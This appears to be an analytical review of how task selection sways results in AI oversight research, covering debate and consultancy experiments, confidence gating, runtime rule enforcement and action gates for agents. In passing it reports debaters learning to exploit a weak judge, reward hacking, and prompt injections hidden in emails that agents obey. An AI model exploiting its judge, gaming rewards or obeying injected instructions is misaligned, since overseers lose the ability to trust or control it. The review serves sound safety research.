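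With Gemini, the Tang structure scored 27.2% on PinchBench and the single agent scored 63.8%. Repeated rejection does not explain this gap, because the Tang runs averaged 5.6 steps, about the same as the 5.9 steps with MiniMax, where Tang did best. On the same 23 tasks, the Tang structure raised the score by 57 points with one model, lowered it by 37 with another and did not change it with the third. When an experiment tests a mechanism with only one model, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

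### What changes between one benchmark and another

Fei and colleagues think that structure matters less on ClaweBench because its tasks are so hard that their difficulty outweighs everything else. This may be right, but the two benchmarks also differ in task length, the tools involved and the number of tasks in each kind of work. Grading could matter too. PinchBench uses scripts that check files, a language model that judges quality, or both, and the language model may give higher scores to the fuller answers that a team of agents tends to write. Results from two benchmarks can show that the effect of a structure varies, but not which of these differences changed it.

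The results also show no sign that anyone chose tasks to favour a structure. Kilo Code built PinchBench to help people choose between models, and Fei and colleagues published the benchmark on which the large gaps disappeared. But their abstract gives only the 57-point figure, so someone who reads only the abstract will mistake a result from 23 tasks for a general one.

Writing tasks at several levels of difficulty can help narrow down the cause. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) generated tasks at four levels, from a review within one subject to conflicts between company executives with no single correct answer. A language model graded the answers from 0.25 to 1. Teams built on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.986 at the easiest level and 0.614 at the hardest.

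Dochkina reports that enlarging a team from 64 agents to 256 does not improve quality, but the test used the easiest tasks, on which 64 agents already scored 0.964. A larger team could have gained at most 0.036, so the finding may not hold for harder tasks.

The result also depended on the model, since letting agents pick their own roles raised quality by 3.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5. Dochkina acknowledges that limits set by some model providers kept some runs from finishing, which may have biased the comparison. If harder tasks make more calls to the provider, their runs would be the most likely to be missing.

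### The same bank cases with less information

A cleaner test uses one set of cases and changes a single feature. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the research laboratory of the bank Santander, did roughly this with 300 invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case has a risk score, a completeness score for its file, and flags for matters such as sanctions. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, conditionally approve, escalate, defer or decline each case.

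In the baseline arm, the model read a written policy and applied it by itself. In the other arm, fixed rules decided the clear-cut cases, for example by deferring any file with a completeness score under 0.15, and further checks constrained how the model decided the rest. The researchers then altered the cases. In the low-information version, they cut each file's completeness score to between 30% and 70% of its original value and removed one or two flags. In another version they changed the risk scores slightly, mostly upwards, and in a third they moved many cases close to the rules' thresholds.

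They measured accuracy mainly with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no decision, with TP and TN as the numbers of correct yeses and noes and FP and FN as the numbers of wrong ones, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A value of 1 means every decision is correct, and 0 means the decisions are unrelated to the correct answers. Unlike with plain accuracy, a system gets no credit for always choosing the most common answer. The study uses a version of the measure that handles five possible decisions.

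A second measure, used only for deferrals, is how useful the explanation would be to a human reviewer. It combines three scores between 0 and 1, for naming the details of the case, explaining why they prevent a decision, and stating what would resolve the case. The combined score is the cube root of their product, so a zero on any of the three makes it zero. One vague deferral, whose stated reason for further review was that the situation was complex, scored 0.28.

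| Cases | MCC, written policy | MCC, fixed rules added | Advantage in MCC | Advantage in deferral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.433 | 0.884 | 0.451 | 0.468 |
| Higher risk | 0.437 | 0.830 | 0.393 | 0.444 |
| Low information | 0.204 | 0.285 | 0.081 | 0.565 |
| Near thresholds | 0.294 | 0.534 | 0.240 | 0.354 |

In the low-information cases, the rules' advantage in accuracy nearly disappears, but their advantage in explanation is at its largest. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González consider this split their central finding and conclude that governance can remain good when accuracy falls.

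Much of the split arises because the two measures score the same deferral differently. Completeness averaged 0.52 in the baseline cases, so it should average about 0.26 in the low-information cases, which have half the file removed. One of the rules overrides the model whenever completeness is below 0.3, usually by deferring the case. The researchers fixed the correct answers before removing any information, so a case that deserved approval with a full file still has "approve" as its correct answer. If the rule defers that case, the deferral counts as an error under MCC, even though a careful bank might want it. But every deferral that a rule produces gets full marks on the deferral score, because the rules' standard wording always cites the relevant threshold.

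De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González report that the model's own explanations were no better with the rules in place than without them. If those explanations were as good as the ones in the written-policy arm, the rules must have made about 67% of all deferrals in the baseline cases and 79% in the low-information cases to produce the reported results. The rules' larger advantage in the low-information cases could then come entirely from more cases triggering a rule, without any explanation getting better. Someone who wanted to show the rules at their best could use complete files and report accuracy, or use incomplete files and report the deferral score.

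The evidence is stronger for the fall in the accuracy advantage than for the change in the deferral score advantage. In low-information cases, the remaining accuracy advantage is 0.081, but the margins of error on the two MCC values are 0.12 and 0.11, so the true advantage could be zero. The intervals for the deferral score advantage overlap, at 0.36 to 0.58 for baseline cases and 0.50 to 0.63 for low-information cases.

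Plain accuracy is easier to apply to a real bank, because it can be averaged over a mix of cases. The rules raised accuracy by 48.7 points on the baseline cases and 5.7 points on the low-information ones, so a bank with half its files incomplete in this way would gain about 27 points. That figure may be too high, because the correct answers came from a formula that used the same risk scores and flags as the rules. The paper warns that its mix of clear and ambiguous cases may not match a real bank's.

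### Asking a person when the model is unsure

Another common mechanism lets an agent act when it reports high confidence and refers the decision to a person when it reports low confidence. This helps only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to error, sending the least confident fifth of decisions to a person would catch about a fifth of the errors, the same as picking decisions at random.

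*Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a study summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested confidence-gating with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,004 decisions from four benchmarks. Three are sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In the fourth, SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix real software faults, which come from 12 open-source projects according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Confidence was a useful signal for structured question answering but of little value for the software tasks. Because the study is small, its author trusts this contrast more than the exact estimates.

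Results were similar on a different software benchmark. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. They measured how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. For estimates made before or after the agent attempted the task, this rate was between 0.51 and 0.64, while chance would give 0.5.

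The estimates were also far too high. When reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Across the three models, 72% of the estimates for failed work were 0.7 or above, so a gate with that threshold would have passed most of the failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs first, that share fell to 45%. The overestimation therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a better one might reduce the contrast between questions and software.

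Exam questions and software tasks also differ in structure and grading. An exam question needs one answer, while a software fix takes many steps, any of which can go wrong after the model's initial judgment. Software benchmarks grade a fix by running tests, and if the tests reject some correct fixes, even a perfect confidence signal will look inaccurate. The four benchmarks therefore show that a result from exam questions should not be carried over to coding agents, but they don't show which of these differences is responsible.

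*A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*, an appeal for research funding, describes how such a mismatch came about. The developer of a tool that uses confidence gates realised that there was no evidence that they worked, and tested the idea on 321,105 answers from 15 chat models because these were "the easiest data available". On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, confidence scored 0.71 overall, 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Mixtral. These figures need independent checking because the developer hopes to build a business on the tool. The appeal acknowledges that they concern factual questions, while the gate is meant to control actions such as sending emails and moving money. Confidence may well work best on factual questions, so choosing data for convenience could have favoured the gate without anyone intending it.

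## Debate and other oversight methods tested with judges

A gate that refers a decision to a person helps only if the person decides correctly. That is hard when the AI knows more or reasons better than the person, and methods for dealing with this problem are called *scalable oversight*. Researchers usually test these methods on questions with known answers. A *judge*, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks one of two answers with some kind of help from a stronger model, and researchers measure how often the judge is right. The questions are the task set, and the results have depended heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

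### The methods step by step

Suppose the question is whether a tenant may end a lease early, and the correct answer is yes.

In *direct answering*, the judge reads the question and both answers and picks one without help, so this is the natural baseline. If the question is about a document, the judge may answer with or without reading it.

In *consultancy*, the experimenters assign one of two answers to a stronger model, the consultant, and half the time they assign the wrong one. The consultant argues for its assigned answer, the judge questions the consultant for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge decides. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would choose itself, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

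In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers. In a typical version, each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, and then they respond to each other for two more rounds. The judge reads the transcript and decides. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so the debater with the correct answer should usually win. In *open debate*, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to argue against it.

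### Reading questions with a hidden text

An experiment on overseeing a stronger AI needs debaters who have an advantage over the judge. Early experimenters created this advantage by letting only the debaters read the story that the questions were about. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Most of the questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long documents.

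Even on these questions, the results were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 debated instead. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it worked with AI debaters.

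Khan and colleagues reduced QuALITY to 400 questions with two answers each, and limited the stories roughly to science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Kenton and colleagues reused this set and list its advantages: the experimenter controls who has the information, the story settles the question, and the wrong answer is plausible.

Those are good properties for a first test, but they also leave a lot of room for debate to help. A judge who can't see the story and can't guess the answer starts near 50% accuracy, so debate can add up to 50 points. If the judge could already answer 85% of the questions correctly, debate could add at most 15 points. If the story contains enough evidence to settle the question, the debater with the correct answer always has something to quote.

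It is also unclear how much the debating itself contributed. According to Kenton and colleagues, the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that the verified quotations mattered more than the arguments, since judges did better with the quotations alone than with both. Extra rounds did not help either, so letting debaters attack each other's answers may have had little benefit. On these questions, debate may have helped mostly by showing the judge the right passages.

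### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held on other questions. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very hard science. The ninth had questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

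Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with direct answering depended on the questions and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

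On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant. The single gain without a hidden text (p = 0.037) is weak evidence, because a p-value that low is not surprising among this many comparisons. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no advantage on these questions.

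Every judge did best on the reading questions when it read the text. Debate therefore recovered part of the performance that judges lost when the experimenters withheld the text, which is useful only where the judge can't read the source.

GPQA, a set of hard science questions, appears in both columns. The original version has no text hidden from the judge. In the other version, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters, but not the judge, an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Someone who wanted to show debate at its best could therefore turn an unfavourable question into a favourable one without changing its wording.

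The judges' mistakes suggest why results differ between the two kinds of question. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Quotations can make up for a text the judge hasn't read, but a judge who can't follow the logic of a question may also be unable to follow the debate about it.

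Another possible explanation is that judging a debate is unfamiliar to the models, which developers tune to answer questions directly. If so, the same questions might show a larger benefit with models trained to judge debates, or with human judges.

### A consultant that is wrong half the time

Debate's wins over consultancy are less impressive than they look. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

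When the consultant could choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. The same credulous judge would get the same scores. Assigned consultancy therefore has about four times as many cases of wrong advice as open consultancy on the reading questions, and about three times as many on the other text questions. This is the same prevalence problem as before, but with wrong advice instead of violations.

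In the open versions, judges were somewhat less accurate with debate than with consultancy when the stronger model had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. Which method gives higher accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the stronger model is wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose debate lowers accuracy by 5 points compared with consultancy when the model is right and raises it by 25 when the model is wrong. Debate is then 10 points better overall if the model is wrong half the time, but 1.4 points worse if it is wrong 12% of the time. The results did reverse on the reading questions, where debate had beaten assigned consultancy but open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate.

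Reweighting the assigned results to match the realistic share of wrong advice would not fully fix this, because judges did worse when the consultant had freely chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions the consultant gets wrong on its own are harder than average, whereas the assigned errors included both easy and hard questions.

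The 50/50 design is defensible. Kenton and colleagues intend it to simulate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones and so reward both equally. It also gives experimenters many examples of bad advice to study. But its results describe a model that is as likely to mislead as to inform, so a company whose model is right 88% of the time also needs the comparison with open consultancy.

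### What people already know

Human judges' own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. In Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who answered hard questions while talking to a language model outscored both the model alone and people alone. This seemed to show that people could catch the model's errors by questioning it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a duller explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the others, for a score of 47.5%. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 75.5% (30% plus 65% of the remaining 70%), and nobody has evaluated anything the model said. If k is the share of questions the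 person knows and m is the model's accuracy on those questions,

gain over the model alone = k(1 − m)

The gain is zero on questions that nobody in the experiment knows, and it shrinks towards zero as models improve.

The evidence for this explanation is conversation length. On general knowledge questions, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong. In a replication the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If the benefit came from cross-examination, one might expect the people who ended up right to have sent more messages. But harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern fits the simple strategy without establishing it. On the QuALITY reading questions, message counts did not differ significantly, and Recchia and colleagues say that their explanation does not account for the gain there.

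They then ran two experiments on questions that people were unlikely to be able to answer. For the first, they tested GPT-3.5 in various fields and kept four in which it was right about 75% of the time: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They assembled 48 questions in each field, 36 of which the model had answered correctly. Each of the 192 participants discussed four questions with the model, three that it had originally got right and one that it had got wrong.

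The participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the model's own 75%. Half had read arguments by the model for both answers before the conversation. This group finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but their improvements did not differ significantly. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong.

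The result that participants did worse than the model alone depends on the researchers' choice to set the model's accuracy at 75%. Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong (37.5%), which implies that they were right in about 82% of the others. If those two rates stayed the same, participants would have scored about 60% on questions where the model was right half the time, 10 points ahead of it, and about 78% on questions where it was right 90% of the time, 12 points behind. They would have matched the model at an accuracy of about 68%. The rates would probably shift somewhat, since people might trust a worse model less.

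Some of the 72 successes also depended little on good judgement. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, participants noticed a contradiction in the model's responses, worked out the answer from those responses, or both.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right for 75% of the questions in each field, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. Specialists who checked the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong judged only about 40% of it likely to help, so the experiment tested mediocre guidance.

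Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answer also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was small and not part of the randomised comparison, so its results can't show that seeing the AI's answer did harm, but they make it doubtful that the answer helped much.

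Recchia and colleagues chose fields that few people know, which removed the knowledge that could have let participants correct the model, so their questions were no more neutral than Bowman's. They did this deliberately because they expect people to have less and less of that advantage. In the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), they caution that the null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

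### When a person adds something

A wider comparison supports the idea that relative ability matters. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, the pooled results show that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding baseline, because a user doesn't always know which of the two is better. People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

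The type of work also mattered, with average losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation. A researcher who tests human oversight on tasks that people still do better than AI should therefore expect a favourable result, but the same tasks may give an unfavourable one after the next model release. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that relative ability causes the difference. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

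One response is to ask people only about the cases where they can help, again using the AI's confidence to identify those cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which this kind of routing improved image classification. Routing did less well in a 2026 experiment on a broader set of tasks, which used 1,886 items to test knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long documents and deception detection. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the items, and combining its judgments with people's raised this to 69.3%.

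People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The real system achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

Low confidence also picked out items that were hard for both people and the AI. On these items, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so handing the items to unaided people would have lowered accuracy. People who saw the AI's top two answers were right 38.3% of the time, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions and seldom because they overruled wrong ones. If a study reported only the improvement from 28.4% to 38.3%, the help would look valuable, although the gain over the AI alone was 0.6 percentage points.

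### Human and AI judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates without a hidden text and used both people and AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

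Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. With assigned consultancy, accuracy changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started 10 points lower, so comparing the changes in accuracy exaggerates the difference between the methods. The final scores are 8.9 points apart, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small (the percentages imply 92 and 80 people). The evidence that debate helped judges is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than consultancy.

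Most AI judges with no assigned belief started with much higher accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve any of the others. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People had far more to learn from these debates than GPT-5.2 did, so the contrast in the paper's title may partly reflect a choice of topics that models know much better than people do.

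Which method does better could also depend on the mix of judges. Carro and colleagues used prompts to give copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs. Copies with true beliefs had a final accuracy of 93% after debate and 75% after consultancy, while those with false beliefs had 8% and 21%. Debate is therefore more accurate overall only if more than about 41% of the judges start with true beliefs. The experiment's even split was a sensible way to measure changes in both directions, but it does not estimate how often real supervisors start out right. Prompted beliefs may also imitate real ones poorly, since the prompt told the model both to hold its view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

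### Does a hidden text stand in for a gap in ability?

The main defence of hidden-text questions is that they stand in for a future in which AI systems know and understand far more than their supervisors. Researchers couldn't test that situation directly when this work began, and without a substitute they would have had to wait for stronger systems before testing any way to supervise them. Hiding a text from the judge creates a large gap in knowledge that the experimenter controls, and the experimenter can still check the judge's answer against a known one.

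The results on other kinds of gap support only part of this defence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges who lacked facts that the debaters had, though nobody had hidden a document from them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A hidden story seems to be a fair model of that situation, which could easily arise with AI agents. For example, a supervisor might have no time to read a long log but be able to check a passage that a debater quotes from it.

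The defence is weaker for gaps in reasoning. On Kenton and colleagues' mathematics, logic and science questions, debate added little or nothing for the judges they considered most informative. Carro and colleagues cite similar null results by Elasky and colleagues (2026) on code and logic, where debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A large benefit on hidden-text questions is therefore not good evidence that debate would help supervisors check a proof that is too difficult for them.

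Questions without a hidden text could, however, make debate look worse than it is, because some judges already knew most of the answers and others were nearly as capable as the debaters. Nearly all these experiments also used models that had only been told to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them by debating. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train them. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than a standard method of training on AI feedback.

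## Rule enforcement tested on benchmarks built by its own authors

In *runtime enforcement*, software checks each of an agent's actions against written rules before the action runs, so no judge is needed. The people who build a rule checker often write its tests from the same rules. A high score then shows that the checker applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover what happens in real work.

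### How a rule stops an action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Im used. A shop's policy says that the agent must confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. A customer asks to return a camera, and the agent immediately proposes to look up the order.

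Their system, Agent-C, keeps a list of everything the agent has done. It adds the proposed lookup to the end, queries the shop's database where a rule requires it, and uses a logic solver to check whether the longer list would break a rule. In this case it would, because the agent hasn't confirmed who the customer is. Agent-C therefore rejects the lookup and makes the model generate new actions until one complies or the retries run out.

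Some violations consist of a missing step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video from a moving car. The agent estimates the camera's motion and, without validating the estimate, uses it to mark pedestrians and vehicles. Each action looks harmless on its own, so a checker can catch the violation only by tracking which step produced each result and whether the agent validated that result before using it.

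In the shop example, a correctly implemented rule can also fail to match the policy behind it. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts the original method or any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Someone writing tests from that rule would probably try a new PayPal account, which it rejects, and a gift card, which it accepts, but would be less likely to try a gift card that isn't the customer's. The printed identity rule mentions only identification by email, so tests written from it wouldn't reveal that it blocks customers who give their name and postcode. The printed rules may be simplified, and other parts of the system may cover these cases, but such mistakes are easy to make and hard to find with tests that repeat them.

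With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised compliance with the policy from 77.4% to 100%. Agent-C blocks every action that breaks its rules, so compliance could have fallen below 100% only if the rules were wrong or the scoring used different ones. The share of tasks the agent completed while complying rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. This smaller gain is more informative, because blocking useful work could easily have lowered that share.

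### When the rules and the tests have the same source

A *co-designed benchmark* is a set of tasks written by the people who built the mechanism being tested, or drawn from the same rules or failure cases as the mechanism. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) used 20 scenarios to test three ways of deciding whether an agent may use a tool during a task. One checker applies formal logic rules, another uses risk scores and hand-written checks, and the third is a language model that reads the policy. All three classified every scenario correctly.

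Some scenarios combine steps that look acceptable individually but are dangerous together, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. ToolGuardian has rules for exactly these combinations, and removing those rules made its results much worse. The rules therefore affect performance in these scenarios, as one would expect if the rules and scenarios came from the same list of dangers. But the result is little evidence of how well ToolGuardian handles dangers missing from that list.

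Even if the 20 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. All three checkers got full marks, so the scenarios also can't show which is best. ToolGuardian did less well on a test that relied more on other people's code. It had to decide which of 16 tools to admit, and half were malicious variants of real open-source tools. Its best version was right about 88% of the time. Evidence from the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also led it to block more harmless tools.

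*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) draws both its mechanisms and its tests from one body of industrial cases. In one case, a program published a map and received a success code, but users got an error message or a blank image. The team responded by requesting the map as a user would and checking the image. Huang and colleagues built a small simulation of this process, injected faults of the same kind, and compared versions with and without the checks. They did the same for two other cases, with 12 families of faults for each.

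The full set of mechanisms finished the job correctly or safely refused in 11 of 12 families in each simulation, while the simple baselines did so in 2, 2 and 1. Programmers write tests like these after fixing a bug to make sure it stays fixed, and the results are good evidence that the fixes work. But the faults in the tests were chosen based on past failures, so the score doesn't measure how often the mechanisms would help with new ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their figures "constructed challenge-suite results, not production success rates". In every simulation, the mechanisms failed when the evidence they relied on was wrong. Teams are probably least likely to think of this kind of failure when designing the checks.

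VIGIL's tests depend less on its authors, because the 152 labelled runs came from two existing benchmarks. VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 72 of the runs, or 47%, contained a violation. Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of real tool bundles from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34 of them, or 16%. If its error rates were the same there, only about 65% of its alarms would be correct. The second set also exposed a defect in NVIDIA's own specifications, which the maintainer acknowledged. A test written from those specifications would probably have contained the same defect.

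### Two studies of gates on the same airline tasks

Two 2026 studies used tau2-bench to test checks that run before an agent acts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu) found that its gates raised task success, while Im found no significant effect.

Reddy and colleagues studied violations that produce no error message. The benchmark's airline tools will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. When GPT-4o mini ran the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The researchers wrote four short programs to act as gates. One checks the fare, timing, insurance and flight status before a cancellation. The other three check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it. If a gate rejects an action, the agent receives the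 reason and can try something else.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline | 50 airline, 40 retail |
| Agent models | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Checks | Programs that read the database | A language model that reads the policy and a shortened conversation |
| Runs per task in each arm | 5, then 15 in a repeat with GPT-4o mini | 3 |
| Interventions | At least one rejection in 83 of 250 runs (GPT-4o mini) | Last gate ended the conversation in 15 of 540 runs |
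| Main result | Success rose by 12.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2) | No significant change in forbidden actions or correct decisions |

The repeat with GPT-4o mini gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 21.3. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody repeated that test.

Task choice explains some of the difference between the headline results. Im's results include retail tasks, where the gates showed no benefit. The tools in those tasks already block many forbidden changes, which leaves the gates less to prevent. Reddy and colleagues also found no benefit when they tried a set of gates on eight retail tasks. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

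But both studies ran all 50 airline tasks, apart from possible differences between versions of the benchmark, so the choice of tasks can't explain why their airline results differ. Within the airline set, the measured benefit depends heavily on the tasks. In the same run, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues picked because they were rich in the violations their gates target, which implies an average gain of about 9 points on the other 42. If they had published only the eight, they would have reported more than twice the benefit measured on the whole set. They present this themselves as a warning about subsets.

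Low statistical power (too little data to detect a real effect) might explain part of Im's null result. Im gives no confidence intervals for the gates' effects, but the published counts and p-values imply rough ones. On airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the rate of forbidden changes was 20.7% without the gates and about 5 points lower with them, and the interval for that reduction runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. The gates may therefore have halved the rate, even though the experiment did not establish that they reduced it at all.

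Low statistical power is a weaker explanation for the lack of any gain in correct decisions. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the decision was correct only without the gates in 21 pairs of runs and only with them in 14. That is a loss of about 5 points, with an interval from roughly −15 to +5, which excludes a gain of 12 points. However, the two studies defined success differently. Im counted a decision as correct if the agent changed the database when a change was due and left it alone otherwise. Reddy and colleagues used the benchmark's own score, which also requires the change to have the right content.

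The checks themselves are a more likely explanation. The cancellation gate reads the reservation in the database and applies a fixed rule. In an audit against the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 of its blocks were correct. Im's checking model sometimes rejected legitimate requests because the shortened conversation it worked from left out the relevant fact. Programs can also be poor checks, as only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. Neither study can therefore show whether gates work in general.

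It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from fitting the gates to the tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline policy, selected the set of four using results from their cheaper model, and tested them on the same 50 tasks. The repeat used new random seeds but the same tasks, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the gates may not work on other requests. They acknowledge the problem and recommend freezing the gates and testing them on unseen tasks. They also cite the 161 correct blocks as partial evidence against overfitting. That evidence is limited because the blocks come from repeated runs of the same tasks, and a gate's precision doesn't measure violations that no gate covers.

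The paper's conclusion that the cancellation gate produced most of the gain is uncertain. Removing that gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success. The drop may be small because another gate stops some of the same bad cancellations.

### Testing rules on recordings made by others

Researchers can avoid writing their own tests by using public ones. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules that take an agent's history into account keep their advantage on existing recordings of agent runs. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money, and applied them to the recordings without running any agent.

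Most of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Some of its runs contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in an email or web page for the agent to obey. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. At those rates, if one run in 100 were a successful attack and the rest contained no attack, only about 2% of flagged runs would be successful attacks. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a set of 483 recorded chains of harmless-looking steps that end in a harmful one. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

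The false alarms occurred mainly because AgentDojo's simulated user gives one instruction and never speaks again. Nobody can approve anything, so every risky type of action breaks the approval rule. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs. In 52.5% of tau-bench recordings, however, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. Of the two benchmarks, only tau-bench can therefore test an approval rule, no matter how well the rule is written.

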